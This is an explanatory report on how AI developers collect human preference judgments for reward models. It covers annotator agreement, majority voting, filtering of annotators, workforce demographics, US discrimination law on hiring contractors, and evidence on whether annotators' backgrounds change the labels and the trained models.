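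By 2020 that gap had closed. The researchers agreed with each other about as much as before, with a kappa of 0.46, so the task had probably not become much clearer to them. The annotators had improved, and OpenAI had meanwhile moved from collecting answers instantly to collecting them in large batches, written fuller guidelines and begun giving annotators feedback itself. These changes came together, and annotators now chose between two summaries instead of four, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But training and contact with the researchers seem a more likely explanation than recruiting better people, since Scale AI was one of the sources of annotators both times.

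On summaries by one early model, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The difference could easily be chance, as the standard errors were 2 and 4 points. Annotators may also be better than individual researchers at applying the researchers' shared standard, especially if they do the task all day. Over the whole training set, annotators agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time, ranging from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the strongest on the easiest.

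That range makes it risky to compare projects. Anthropic's conversations, for example, may simply have been harder to judge than short summaries.

### What a majority vote adds

If annotators make independent mistakes, a developer can cancel some of them by asking several people and taking the majority. When each person is right with probability p, the chance that at least two out of three are right is

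p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

In 2020, OpenAI tested majority voting on training comparisons that enough people had judged. A single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three agreed 77% of the time. If annotators' disagreements with the researchers had been independent of one another, the majority would have agreed 81% of the time. The shortfall of four points suggests that annotators shared some of these disagreements, which extra votes would not remove.

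However, the 81% benchmark is based on the researchers always being right. If they also make independent mistakes, their 73% agreement with each other implies that each is right about 84% of the time. An annotator who agrees with them 72% of the time is then right about 82% of the time. A majority of three such annotators would be right 92% of the time, but would agree with a researcher only 78% of the time, because the researcher is sometimes wrong. OpenAI's observed figure is only one point lower, so it is weak evidence of shared disagreement.

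One annotator agreed with a researcher 72% of the time, and the majority of three did so 77% of the time. This improvement suggests that at least some of the disagreement was error rather than a difference in taste. If every comparison were either obvious to everyone or a matter on which people split evenly, the majority would agree with a researcher no more often than one annotator does.

OpenAI nevertheless collected only one judgment for most comparisons so that it could cover more of them. This was probably the right choice for training data. Three annotators who are right 82% of the time provide about 1.8 times as much information by judging three different pairs as by voting on one, according to the earlier formula for how many comparisons a developer needs. Voting makes more sense in the final evaluation of a model, where the developer needs a reliable verdict on a limited set of answers.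 OpenAI used the majority vote of three annotators for its final evaluations in 2019.

### Whether leaving out weak annotators helps

OpenAI fired its lowest-performing annotators during the 2020 project. But when it tried leaving out the data of workers with poorer agreement rates, the reward model did not improve. Choices that annotators had made with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but leaving them out was still worse than keeping them. Stiennon and colleagues write that their attempts to filter the data generally hurt the reward model's accuracy. They do not report the size of these effects.

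A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the developer wants to detect a slight general preference and counts every comparison equally. The strength of the signal, relative to the noise, is proportional to

(N₁d₁ + N₂d₂) / √(N₁ + N₂), where d = 2a − 1

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of comparisons from a strong and a weak group of annotators, a is the share of its choices that a group gets right, and d measures how far that is above chance. Take 9,000 comparisons from people who are right 90% of the time and 1,000 from a weaker group:

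| What the developer does | Signal |
|---|---|
| Leaves out the weaker group | 75.9 |
| Keeps them, and they are right 80% of the time | 78.0 |
| Keeps them, and they are right 70% of the time | 76.0 |
| Keeps them, and they are right 60% of the time | 74.0 |
| Replaces their work with 1,000 comparisons from the strong group | 80.0 |

A small group of weaker annotators is worth keeping if they beat chance by at least half as much as everyone else does. Annotators who guess fall far below that threshold. OpenAI's annotators had all passed paid training that required a minimum agreement rate, so even the weakest were probably above it.

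The last row also explains how OpenAI could be right both to fire weak annotators and to keep their data. Firing someone frees money for a better annotator, but deleting the work they have already finished saves no money.

OpenAI also hired unscreened annotators for InstructGPT, through the same channels as the main team. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened team. The gap is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. This result undermines any claim that screening is necessary for high agreement, but it does not show that the screening test picked worse people. OpenAI had screened for alertness to what different groups find offensive, which might make a team disagree more, and the unscreened annotators may have agreed partly because they shared a simple habit, such as preferring longer answers. The comparison was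 also not a randomised experiment.

OpenAI also had the unscreened group judge finished models, to see whether InstructGPT pleased only the people who had trained it. The unscreened group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened annotators did. OpenAI also tested how well reward models predict the preferences of annotators left out of their training data, but it used only the screened team, so the test doesn't show how well they predict unscreened people's preferences.

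Evidence from Skywork AI appears more favourable to filtering. The company gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People verified a small part, and language models and reward models then used those examples to sort the rest. In tests on an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the starting reward model, while adding filtered pairs improved it steadily. Reversing the labels on discarded pairs and adding them back helped further. This suggests that many of those labels were consistently wrong, because reversing random labels would not have made them more useful.

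Skywork AI filtered pairs rather than annotators, and many public pairs were labeled by AI instead of people, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of removing human annotators. Another of its experiments is more relevant, because the same annotators checked data in three different ways. The starting reward model had an average benchmark score of 71.0.

| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
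|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for that pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, chatbots and the full checking procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The three sets of data could differ by up to 0.6 points before any checking, so the first gain may not be real. The third gain is large enough to matter, and it came from giving the same people better information and tools, which a developer can do without deciding whom to remove. But the benchmarks partly measure whether a reward model picks correct answers, so the benefit may be smaller for questions of taste.

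### Annotators who disagree with themselves

A developer can also ask an annotator the same question twice and check whether the answers match. This does not require comparing the answers with a correct one or with the majority's, so it seems fairer to people with unusual opinions.

People often judge the same pair of answers differently the second time, even when the answers were written for them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first found one answer much better and 58.6% when they had found it only slightly better. A repeat judgment of "about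 the same" did not count as a match, so fewer than 32% may have reversed their choice. The sample is small, and with only 29 slight preferences, the 58.6% is compatible with guessing.

If other annotators are similar, much of the disagreement between people could come from this instability. Someone who matches their own earlier choice 68% of the time behaves as if they had a stable preference but recorded it correctly only 80% of the time. Two such people with identical preferences would also agree just 68% of the time, close to the rates OpenAI found between different annotators. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but developers should be cautious about treating 70% agreement as proof that people want different things.

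The researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences because the slight ones were so unreliable, and this gives a cleaner test. But low-confidence choices still helped OpenAI's reward model, which suggests that developers should not automatically drop slight preferences from training data.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some responses do not reflect any stable preference. One participant in PRISM scored the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In it, a chatbot replied to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, and it is hard to see what opinion those scores could express. Other cases are less clear. A participant scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

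The wording of a prompt also affects ratings. In another dataset, 100 people rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Two prompts asked in different words how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One person rated them 100 and 0. The average ratings also differed, at 80 and 65, so the difference was more than random noise, and a developer could not remove it by hiring more annotators.

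To find unreliable annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person on each theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance of random selections of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings within a theme vary as much as their ratings in general. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. In panels of five annotators, filtering out the inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

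The appendix reports that verdicts changed on 17 prompts when only consistent people voted and on 11 when only inconsistent people voted, but it doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%, so that figure needs some caution. The researchers also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

A more basic problem with the measure is that a careful reader should rate prompts on the same theme differently, because the prompts were chosen to range from harmless to clearly harmful. Someone who rates every prompt about self-harm at 90, perhaps reacting only to the topic, will have a lower ratio than someone who gives 20 to a request for safety advice and 95 to a request for methods. Filtering by this ratio could therefore favour people with strict, general rules over people who read the details, which might explain why the "consistent" group was harsher.

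Giving annotators the same item again avoids this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. With 20 repeats, the estimate for a person whose true consistency is 80% has a standard error of 9 points, so the test will find only very erratic annotators. Age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers would have to test for it during the work.

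### What a filter removes

The best argument for filtering is that it can remove guesses and misunderstandings, which don't reflect anyone's opinions. If an annotator prefers an answer because they didn't notice that it contained an invented quotation, keeping that mistake in the data doesn't help other annotators who share their politics or taste. Removing such errors can also make real disagreement easier to see.

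The objection to removing annotators who often disagree with the majority is that a developer usually cannot tell errors from opinions by looking at the choices, so the filter treats them alike. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer blunt answers, 70% prefer gentle ones, and everyone always chooses accordingly. Those who prefer blunt answers will agree with a randomly chosen colleague about 30% of the time, and those who prefer gentle answers about 70% of the time. A cutoff of 50% would remove everyone who prefers blunt answers, although none of them had made a mistake. The remaining annotators would agree perfectly, and the developer might take this as proof that the filter had worked.

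Ghafouri and colleagues filtered harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (2026), which interprets disagreement in those ratings as systematic and warns against training AI only on what people agree about. Both interpretations can be partly true of the same data, because a person may have a real and unusual view about privacy and still rate nuclear reactors almost at random.

Filtering is easiest to defend when annotators serve in the role Coyne calls extension, or when an answer is factually right or wrong. For contested questions, repeated items are safer than gold items because a consistent dissenter can pass a repeated item. But filtering on repeated items can still change the balance of opinion if people with one view tend to answer less consistently than others. A developer can check for this by comparing the results with and without the people it plans to remove. If the results change mainly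 on contested questions, the filter may be selecting for opinions as well as careful work.

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking annotators to describe what was wrong with a summary instead of only choosing the best one. Two people may disagree about which flaw is worst, but each can usually confirm that the other has found a real one. A developer could then remove annotators who guess while keeping those who read carefully but disagree with the others. Writing descriptions takes longer per item, however, and annotators can now ask a chatbot to write them.

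## Who the annotators are, and whether developers select for background

The range of views in preference data depends first on whom developers and vendors hire as annotators, because later checks can only remove people from that group. The most detailed figures on annotators' backgrounds come from surveys that OpenAI and Anthropic published between 2020 and 2022. Since then, developers and vendors have mostly described annotators by language, location and expertise. Chalkidis found no figures on annotators' age, sex or ethnicity for GPT-4 or later OpenAI models, or for any Llama model.

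### The published surveys

OpenAI surveyed annotators from its 2020 summarization project and later from InstructGPT. In 2022, Anthropic surveyed both a regular group of about 30 people who received its most important tasks and a wider crowd that mainly did red-teaming, which means trying to provoke harmful answers.

| | OpenAI, summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 | Anthropic, regular group, 2022 | Anthropic, red-team crowd, 2022 |
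|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who replied | 21 | 19 of about 40 | 28 of about 30 | 115 of 324 |
| Women | 62% | 44% | 46% | 52% |
| White | 43% | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| Main nationalities | 45% American, 30% Filipino | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | Not published; all lived in the US | Not published; all lived in the US |
| Age | 43% under 30 | 74% under 35 | 46% under 35 | 25% under 35 |
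| University degree | 85% | 89% | 71% | 64% |

Some of these percentages represent very few people. The nationality figures for InstructGPT are consistent with 18 answers, so the 22% who were Filipino were four people and the 17% who were American were three. More than half of the team of about 40 gave no nationality, so the true share of Americans could be anywhere from about 8%, if none of those people was American, to about 63%, if all were. The people who replied may also have been unusually content, since all 19 said they were glad to have done the work.

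The companies surveyed people they had already hired. In 2020 OpenAI told its annotators that the survey was optional and would not affect hiring or firing. The results therefore show who was hired, but not whether anyone had tried to recruit people of a particular age or nationality.

### Ethnicity, nationality and residence

Ten of the 19 annotators who answered InstructGPT's survey identified as Southeast Asian, but only four gave a Southeast Asian nationality, all of them Filipino. One person seems to have skipped the nationality question, so at least five of the ten had nationalities from outside the region. Four respondents were Bangladeshi and one was Indian, and because the published list of ethnicities has no South Asian option, these five probably chose the closest label, though some of the ten could also have been Americans with family from Southeast Asia.

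Chalkidis describes the same annotators as based 53% in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. However, the 53% refers to ethnicity and the 17% to nationality, and the published survey results do not include where people lived. Ouyang and colleagues say elsewhere that most of their annotators lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. They may have known this from hiring records. The nationality figures would not support it, because Americans and Filipinos together made up only 39% of the answers.

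Annotators' ethnicity and country of residence are relevant to different kinds of judgment. InstructGPT's guidelines told annotators that "the president" does not necessarily mean the US president. Someone living in Manila may notice that mistake more quickly than an American of Filipino descent living in Texas, who may be better at recognising an American insult aimed at Filipinos. A survey that records only ethnicity would not distinguish them. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of how research papers from 2018 to 2025 describe their annotators, avoids this problem by recording national origin and residence separately. It counts either as reported only if the paper gives numbers.

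### Anthropic's crowd and the US population

Anthropic compared its red-team crowdworkers with US census figures. It reported that 79% of the crowdworkers were white, against 75.8% of the population, and that 66% had at least a college degree, against 32.9%. Its table gives slightly different figures for the crowdworkers, 82% and 64%, and Anthropic does not explain the discrepancy. By either figure, graduates were about twice as common among the crowdworkers as in the population.

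Anthropic said white people were slightly over-represented, which may understate the gap. The census figure of 75.8% includes white Hispanic people, and the figure without them was about 59%. Only one of the 115 respondents identified as Hispanic, compared with about 19% of the population. The survey seems to have counted each person under a single ethnicity, so some Hispanic workers may have chosen "white". This makes the true gap uncertain. The crowd also included nobody aged 18 to 24.

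Google had a similar problem with its dialogue model LaMDA. *LaMDA* (2022) acknowledges that the crowdworkers may not fully reflect the model's users and that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented. It suggests broader recruiting and statistical estimation as possible remedies.

The usual statistical remedy is to give more weight to people from under-represented groups, but this works poorly when a group is almost absent. To make Hispanic people count for 19% of Anthropic's crowd, the company would have to count its one Hispanic respondent about 22 times and everyone else about 0.8 times. A standard measure of the resulting loss of precision is the effective sample size:

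effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With these weights, estimates from the 115 people would be only as precise as estimates from about 24 equally weighted people, and the estimate of Hispanic opinion would still come from one person.

These surveys also show only each group's share of the workforce, which could be very different from its share of the comparisons used to train a reward model. About 50 of the 324 red-team workers, for example, produced 80% of the attacks. Because the survey was anonymous, Anthropic could not match people's backgrounds to their work and said it was unable to examine whether background had affected the attacks.

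Anonymity would also have made it hard for OpenAI to act on one of its own ideas. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text particularly affects a minority group, a developer may want to give more weight to the preferences of annotators from that group. This requires knowing which annotators belong to the group. A confidential survey could provide that information by storing each annotator's answers under a code, but annotators would have to trust the company with more personal information.

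### What US law allows

OpenAI said it could not, for legal reasons, hire contractors based on demographic criteria, but it did not name a law. Whether US federal law allows this depends on the trait and on whether the annotator is an employee or an independent contractor.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main law on employment discrimination, prohibits employers from selecting employees by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It has a narrow exception for jobs that genuinely require a particular religion, sex or national origin, but none for race. For example, an employer could not use this exception to hire only Black employees to judge text about Black people.

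Many annotators are independent contractors, and many such workers fall outside Title VII (Tarantolo, *From Employment to Contract*, 2006). They have some protection under Section 1981, a law from the period after the American Civil War that gives people the same right to make and enforce contracts regardless of race. In *Brown v. J. Kaz* (2009), a federal appeals court ruled that a contractor could sue for race discrimination under this law (Ogletree Deakins). Three other appeals courts had already reached the same conclusion. Bloomberg Government's *Gig Work, Contractor Status Land on EEOC’s Anti-Bias Radar* is therefore too broad in stating that only employees can bring federal discrimination suits against an employer.

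Section 1981 is narrower than Title VII in other ways. According to Zuckerman Law, another law firm, it covers only race and ethnicity, while Title VII also covers traits such as gender and religion. *From Employment to Contract* adds that Section 1981 applies only to deliberate unequal treatment, not to neutral rules that happen to exclude more people from one group.

| Basis for rejecting a candidate | Employee | Independent contractor |
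|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | Title VII and Section 1981 apply | Section 1981 applies |
| Sex or religion | Title VII applies | Title VII usually does not apply, but state or local law may |
| A neutral rule that excludes more people of one race | Title VII may apply | Section 1981 does not apply |

OpenAI's explanation is therefore well founded for the race or ethnicity of contractors in the United States. Section 1981 also protects white people, so favouring minority candidates would carry legal risk. The federal obstacle is less clear for sex or religion. OpenAI may simply have been cautious, since a court can reclassify a contractor as an employee. State and local laws can also go further than federal law. According to the National Law Review, for example, the District of Columbia's human rights law covers anyone seeking employment, as well as unpaid interns.

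Many of OpenAI's annotators were not American, and Section 1981 protects people "within the jurisdiction of the United States". A candidate living in Bangladesh might have no claim under it, but Bangladeshi law could still restrict what the company asks or does.

Academic researchers are more open than developers about selecting participants by sex and age. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) describes a study in which people compared human tutors with AI tutors. The researchers first hired 21 people through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. To balance the sample, they then hired seven more men and seven more people aged 50 or over. Even so, only 14 of the 35 participants were men, and the median age was 34. The researchers set no target for ethnicity, and 20 participants were Black.

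It is less clear how US discrimination law applies to such participants. Title VII concerns employment, so it would not normally cover someone who takes part in a study. Section 1981 concerns contracts, and an agreement to rate conversations for £9 might count as a contract. *Brown v. J. Kaz* involved a distributor of adjustable beds, not a study participant, so it does not settle the question. A developer could not avoid employment law merely by calling its annotators research participants.

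### Knowledge of a group as a substitute for membership

OpenAI instead asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could identify. This question selects for knowledge about a group rather than membership in it. A man who has moderated a forum on pregnancy may be good at recognising remarks that its users find insulting, but his choice between two answers about pregnancy would not show which one pregnant women prefer. The question therefore suits a developer that wants to detect offence, but it is a poor substitute for a survey of opinion.

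A team that knows many groups between them is less useful when, as with InstructGPT, most comparisons go to only one annotator. Suppose there are 20 groups to cover and each annotator knows three of them, chosen at random. In a team of 40, the chance that at least one person knows a given group is

1 − (17/20)⁴⁰ ≈ 99.8%

But if the developer assigns comparisons at random, a text about that group has only a 3 in 20 (15%) chance of going to someone who knows the group. The developer can get the full benefit of a diverse team only by sending each text to someone who knows the subject, or by having annotators consult one another.

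OpenAI's annotators could ask questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues also generally told them to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. This prevents some uninformed judgments, but if everyone skips the same subject, the reward model gets no training data on that subject.

### Language, country and expertise

Language is the easiest of these criteria to justify, because annotators must be able to read an answer to judge it. At least 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, and the rest included more than 20 other languages. Annotators sometimes used a translation service to judge answers to simple requests in languages they did not speak. They could check whether an answer did what the user had asked, but would have missed much of its tone.

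Projects in other languages have to recruit more deliberately. For PLLuM, a public consortium used competitive procurement to choose a company that would supply outside annotators, and the candidates then had to complete tasks in Polish. To evaluate Aya, its multilingual model, Cohere recruited people for their command of particular languages and did not formally collect demographic information about them. A person can speak fluent Portuguese in Lisbon, São Paulo or Boston, so language alone is weak evidence of where the judgments came from.

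Some projects select annotators by country because they want local knowledge or opinions. *BLEnD* (2024), a test of what language models know about everyday life in different cultures, recruited people for particular countries and regions. Its researchers also stated that they did not discriminate by age, ethnicity, disability or gender. A project can require knowledge of daily life in Ethiopia, for example, and accept anyone who has it.

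The Community Alignment dataset applies this approach to preference data on a large scale. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), it contains the choices of 3,603 people living in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers hired them through a data-labelling platform and told them to follow their own opinions instead of a set standard. The median participant made 67 comparisons, and nobody completed more than 249 conversations. This kept a few prolific workers from dominating the data, as they had in Anthropic's 2022 project. But the dataset covers only five countries, and people who work on a labelling platform may differ from the general population in education, income and familiarity with AI.

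Vendors may also restrict where they recruit for reasons unrelated to annotators' opinions. In 2025, for example, Mercor stopped actively recruiting in US states whose minimum wage was above its new pay rate. Location rules depend on reliable identity checks. AlgorithmWatch described a black market in European accounts, so a developer that buys "European" preferences could unknowingly receive judgments from people on another continent.

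Requiring expertise can also change a workforce's demographics. A strict degree requirement would exclude about two-thirds of US adults, based on the census figure that Anthropic cited, and those excluded would be poorer on average. A degree requirement is reasonable for judging answers about organic chemistry, but if the task is to judge whether an answer about rent arrears is clear or condescending, it would exclude many of the people most likely to need that answer.

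### Google's statement about Gemini

Among developers, Google has said most clearly that it considers protected traits. In a passage on Gemini quoted by Chalkidis, it says that for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives" it considers diversity in gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity.

*Gemini* (2023) explains that Google trained its reward model on human raters' preferences between answers, but Chalkidis notes that the diversity statement does not specify whether it applies to those raters. "Gender presentation", meaning how a person appears to others, would matter more when photographing or filming people than when asking them to compare texts, so Google may have had image or video data in mind. To "consider" diversity could mean anything from setting targets to checking the final mix. Google published figures for LaMDA's crowdworkers that outsiders could compare with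 the population, but Chalkidis found none for Gemini.

The statement also does not conflict with OpenAI's explanation. Google could have advertised more widely or worked with vendors in more countries without rejecting anyone because of a protected trait. It could also have made such choices only for volunteers or research participants.

### What practitioners say

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that preferences between answers are inherently subjective, so developers should choose annotators who reflect the diversity of the population they are building for. Interviews with people who run data projects suggest that many of them agree in principle but find this hard to do.

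*A Hunt for the Snark*, published by Kapania, Taylor and Wang in 2023, is the most direct study of the question. They interviewed 16 AI practitioners and surveyed 44. The practitioners had thoughtful views about annotator diversity but rarely planned for it when producing a dataset. Some could not see how annotators were hired, and others did not know how to use differences in background among the annotators they had. The first problem is likely to be common when a developer buys data through a vendor. The second is harder to solve, because a project that expects one correct label per item has no use for disagreement between annotators, however representative they are.

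*A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) draws on interviews with 30 people who build datasets. One valued annotators with different backgrounds and beliefs but found them hard to recruit, because some personal attributes "might even be illegal to ask about" in a particular country. Another offered $75 or $100 an hour and still struggled to find medical experts to label radiology data. A third wanted local people who knew the architecture to label buildings. Such a project can test candidates on the architecture without asking about their ethnicity.

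Both studies are small, and neither was specifically about preference data for chatbots, so they explain the obstacles better than they measure how often developers overcome them. More recent interviews add little on this point. For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), researchers interviewed ten people between November and December 2025, nine of whom had managed annotation projects. They asked what kind of annotators each project had used, and gave experts, trained annotators, crowdworkers and AI as examples. Those categories describe skill and working arrangements, so a manager could answer fully without mentioning anyone's background.

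## Whether an annotator's background changes the labels and the model

People of different ages, countries or political views may judge the same answers differently. Language models trained on different groups' judgments would not necessarily behave differently, because training combines many people's choices and starts from a model that already has tendencies. Researchers have often compared groups' labels and usually find differences on some questions but not others. They have rarely trained separate models on different groups' labels, and in the most direct experiment of this kind, the effects were small.

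### How groups differ in their judgments

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. They recruited roughly balanced numbers of Asian, Black, Latine and white people from three age groups. Each person answered 16 questions about matters such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a "yes" to any of them meant that the person considered the conversation unsafe.

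The largest gap that Aroyo and colleagues quantified was between Google's safety experts and the majority of public raters, who disagreed on 34% of conversations. In 30% of conversations the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true. Majority voting may account for part of the gap, because a conversation that 40% of raters find unsafe still gets the label "safe".

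Differences between ethnic groups are harder to summarise, because Latine raters agreed with one another most on one measure of agreement and white raters did on two others. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some characteristics influence safety judgments more than others. After they removed careless raters, 23 Black and 25 white raters remained. With groups that small, a gap between them on a single conversation must be about 27 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, so the dataset is better suited to finding patterns across many conversations.

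Removing careless raters also changed the balance between the sexes in the sample, even though the researchers looked for signs unrelated to unpopular opinions, such as implausible speed or giving every conversation the same label. The filter excluded 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* and had each person rate five answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Politics and ethnicity made no significant difference to ratings of toxicity, and gender made none to ratings of emotional awareness.

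These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds. In that case, if half of women rated an answer at or above a given level of toxicity, about 45% of similar men would too. For emotional awareness, 50% of liberals would correspond to 56% of conservatives, and 50% of white participants to 59% of Black participants. These differences are real, but the groups' ratings overlap heavily.

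For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, the source of the earlier example about the South African president, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants talked to 21 models about subjects they chose themselves and rated the answers on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect", without guidelines on what made an answer good. The models' ranking depended on who was rating. Compared with the overall ranking, one Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, a Mistral model rose seven places in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four places in the United States.

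Some of this movement is probably noise. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 participants, the order of the top ten models varied a good deal from sample to sample. People from different places also asked about different subjects, so a model could rank lower in one region because it was weak on the subjects people there asked about most. But people still preferred different answers when they asked almost identical questions, as seven religious and seven non-religious participants did about whether God exists.

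For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Meta's researchers used a fixed set of questions and answers. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the four to differ in values, for example one traditional, one secular and one balanced. In all five countries the average preference was close to "balanced", but a substantial share of people clearly preferred traditional answers and another substantial share clearly preferred secular ones. An American who prefers traditional answers may therefore have more in common with many Indians than with some other Americans.

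### From a difference in labels to a difference in reward

A developer that pools everyone's comparisons turns differences between groups into a single number. Suppose that group X prefers answer A to answer B 30% of the time, and group Y prefers A 90% of the time. The share of choices that go to A is then

share for A = 0.3 × (share of X in the pool) + 0.9 × (share of Y in the pool)

The Bradley-Terry formula converts that share into a reward gap:

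| Pool | Choices for A | Reward of A minus reward of B | Favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% X, 20% Y | 42% | −0.32 | B |
| Two-thirds X, one-third Y | 50% | 0 | Neither |
| 50% X, 50% Y | 60% | +0.41 | A |

Each annotator's opinions stay the same across the rows, but the favoured answer changes because the developer or its vendor hired different people, perhaps for reasons as ordinary as pay rates or time zones.

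Pooling also hides why the share is 42%. The share could also be 42% if every annotator found the two answers almost equally good, in which case it would hardly matter which one the model gave. But in the example, one person in five belongs to a group that strongly favours the answer the model learns to avoid. The reward model cannot distinguish these situations if the data do not record who made each choice. Anthropic's public dataset from 2022 does not link comparisons to individual annotators.

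The example is deliberately extreme. If group Y preferred A only 45% of the time, B would win in every possible mix, and hiring more people from Y would only narrow B's lead. Changing the mix changes the favoured answer only when the groups fall on opposite sides of 50% and the pool is already close to the point where the majority switches. The differences that Ali and colleagues measured, roughly five to nine points from an even split, would change the outcome only on questions where opinion was already closely divided.

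### Models trained on different groups

Ali and colleagues then took equal numbers of ratings from each of two groups and used direct preference optimization to train a separate model on each set. They repeated this with seven language models of between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the answers.

| Groups compared | Difference in people's ratings | Difference between the trained models |
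|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men rated answers 18% less toxic | Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower |
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives rated answers 27% more emotionally aware | Training on liberals' ratings gave emotional awareness scores 0.049 higher |
| White and Black participants | Black participants rated answers 44% more emotionally aware | Training on white participants' ratings gave emotional awareness scores 0.046 higher |

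All three differences between models were statistically significant, and Ali and colleagues describe them as improvements of about three to five percentage points. The differences did not extend to other qualities. For instance, a model trained on women's toxicity ratings was no more or less emotionally aware than one trained on men's.

In the last two results, the groups that saw more emotional awareness produced models with less of it. This is probably because generous raters approve answers that stricter raters would reject, so training on their ratings improves the model less. The scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness. Its ratings matched those of human experts 85% of the time, but if Black participants noticed qualities that the experts and GPT-4o-mini both missed, the model trained on their ratings would look worse than it was. The experiment is therefore good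 evidence that the models differed but weak evidence about which group's model was better.

How the researchers handled disagreement between raters had a larger effect than which group they chose. Compared with no training, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while a majority vote reduced it by 0.158. That difference of 0.084 is more than twice the difference between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. Using only answers on which all raters agreed reduced toxicity by just 0.039, probably largely because only about 15% of the answers were left to train on. The amount of data doesn't explain all of the differences, however, because averaging the ratings for each answer also left fewer labels and still reduced toxicity by 0.229. Unlike a majority vote, an average still partly reflects the minority's view.

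These were ratings of single answers, almost all on one sensitive subject, and the models were small by current standards. A developer that collects comparisons on many subjects would probably see smaller average effects, though perhaps larger ones on some contested questions.

PRISM allows a different test, in which people choose a finished model instead of training one. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small groups of participants, let each group pick the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. In the United States, groups of 100 men tended to pick models that suited the whole population less well than those picked by groups of 100 from the representative sample. Groups of 100 white people picked models that suited the whole population slightly better than the representative groups' choices did, but suited people who were not white less well. Groups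 of ten made poor choices more often than groups of 100.

The model that Americans chose most often was the favourite of only 45% of those who saw it alongside up to three others. A more representative group of annotators can find a better compromise, but some people will still prefer a different model.

### Differences within groups

In Ali and colleagues' data, a group label reveals little about how a person judges toxicity. Agreement on toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa, was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among white participants and 0.44 among Black participants. Some of this disagreement will be carelessness or inconsistency, but people who share a gender or a political label clearly do not share one standard.

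In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing a person's background helps to predict their labels. They combined five datasets, including DICES, into a set of about 147,000 labels from 2,614 people on qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and safety. They then trained a language model to predict each person's label from the text alone, from the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus a number identifying the person.

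Background somewhat improved predictions for annotators whose other labels were in the training data, but the annotator's identification number improved them much more. Using both was hardly better than using the number alone. For new annotators, background gave no meaningful improvement over the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the gain from background came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of traits. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her just as a number would. The model had learned the habits of such individuals instead of those of their groups.

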